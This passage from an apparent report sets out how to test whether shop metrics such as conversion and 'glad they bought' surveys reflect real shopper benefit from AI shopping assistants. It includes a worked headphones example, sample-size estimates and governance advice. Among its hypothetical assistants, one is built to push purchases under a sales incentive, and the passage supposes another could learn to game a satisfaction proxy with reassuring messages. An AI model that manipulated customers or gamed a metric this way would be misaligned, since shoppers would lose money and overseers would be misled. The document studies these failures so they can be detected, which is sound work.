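5. **Count the wrong signs.** Record how often the proxy improved when benefit fell, or the reverse. Also work out how much benefit shoppers would lose if the shop picked its assistant by the proxy.
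6. **Test new products.** Choose the proxy using some products and check it on others, such as insurance if the first study covered headphones and coffee.
7. **Repeat the study after the proxy becomes a target.** Let the shop improve its assistant by that measure for a few months, then measure benefit again.

The headphones example shows what the fifth step might find. Suppose the study tests the plain and promoting assistants and four others. The first of these four talks everyone into buying F, even group 3. The second recommends F to group 1 and P to group 2. The third sends groups 1 and 2 to another shop that sells F for $50, and the fourth talks everyone out of buying. The proxies are the shop's conversion and the share of all shoppers who say they are glad they bought something, at any shop. All changes are relative to having no assistant.

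| Assistant | Change in conversion | Change in share glad they bought | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +30 points | +30 points | +$6 |
| Promoting | +30 points | 0 | −$15 |
| Sells F to everyone | +60 points | +30 points | $0 |
| F for group 1, P for group 2 | +30 points | 0 | −$3 |
| Sends people to a cheaper shop | −40 points | +30 points | +$13 |
| Talks everyone out of buying | −40 points | −40 points | −$16 |

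Five of the assistants change benefit, and for three of those five, conversion changes in the opposite direction. A shop that picked the assistant with the highest conversion would sell F to everyone, and its customers would miss the $13 they could have gained from the assistant that sends them to a cheaper shop.

The share of people glad they bought never has the wrong sign, but it does not detect the losses from two assistants. Three assistants whose benefits range from $0 to $13 also get the same score. A shop could use the measure to rule out some bad assistants, but not to choose the best one.

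The seventh step could change that conclusion. If the shop trained the promoting assistant to make people glad they bought, it might learn to send group 2 reassuring messages about P. The share of people glad they bought would then be 30 points higher than with no assistant, while the benefit was still −$15, so the proxy would have a wrong sign in the second study despite having none in the first.

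Researchers should also check whether a proxy works for different kinds of customers. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score a proxy's reliability and find the groups of users for whom it fails. In the headphones example, dividing up the customers wouldn't make the proxy reliable, because the promoting assistant leaves the share of glad buyers unchanged in both group 1 and group 2, although both groups lose money.

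### How large a study, and who should run it

Benefit is much harder to measure than conversion. By the rule of thumb used earlier for trials, about 44 shoppers in each group are enough to detect a rise in conversion from 40% to 70%. If people's reported gains typically vary by $30, detecting the plain assistant's $6 benefit takes 400 replies per group, and detecting a benefit of $1.50 takes 6,400. Detecting the smaller benefit across seven groups, six with different assistants and one with none, would take 44,800 replies. At $5 each, those replies would cost $224,000, not counting follow-up with people who don't answer. Measuring the proxy in a separate half of each group would require additional shoppers, but those shoppers wouldn't need to answer the survey.

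The number of assistants matters as well as the number of shoppers. It is encouraging if a proxy has the right sign for all six assistants in a study, but a proxy that is right only 61% of the time would do this in about one study out of 20. With 20 assistants, a proxy that is right 86% of the time would have the right sign for all of them, also in about one study out of 20. Both calculations assume that the assistants differ enough to count as separate tests. Six versions that all promote P in slightly different words would add little more evidence than one.

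Combining several proxies takes still more experiments, because researchers must estimate how much weight to give each one. They need at least as many experiments as proxies, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) says they typically need many more. Few shops will have that many experiments with a good measure of benefit. It would be better for several shops to run the same study and pool the results, as long as they sell similar products and use the same survey.

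A shop has to be involved, because only it can assign different assistants to its customers and supply complete order records. But it shouldn't be in sole charge, because it has a reason to want the study to find that conversion is a good enough measure of benefit. A consumer organisation or regulator could choose the reference measure, publish the analysis plan in advance and run the survey. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice kept nearly all its participants until the follow-up, which suggests that a public body could do this well.

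The shop should also have to publish the results for the assistant with the sales incentive, even if it never plans to release that assistant. Shoppers in that group could lose money, so the researchers should get their consent, tell them about the incentive afterwards and refund anyone who regrets the purchase. They should offer the refund after the survey, because offering it earlier could change what people say the product is worth.
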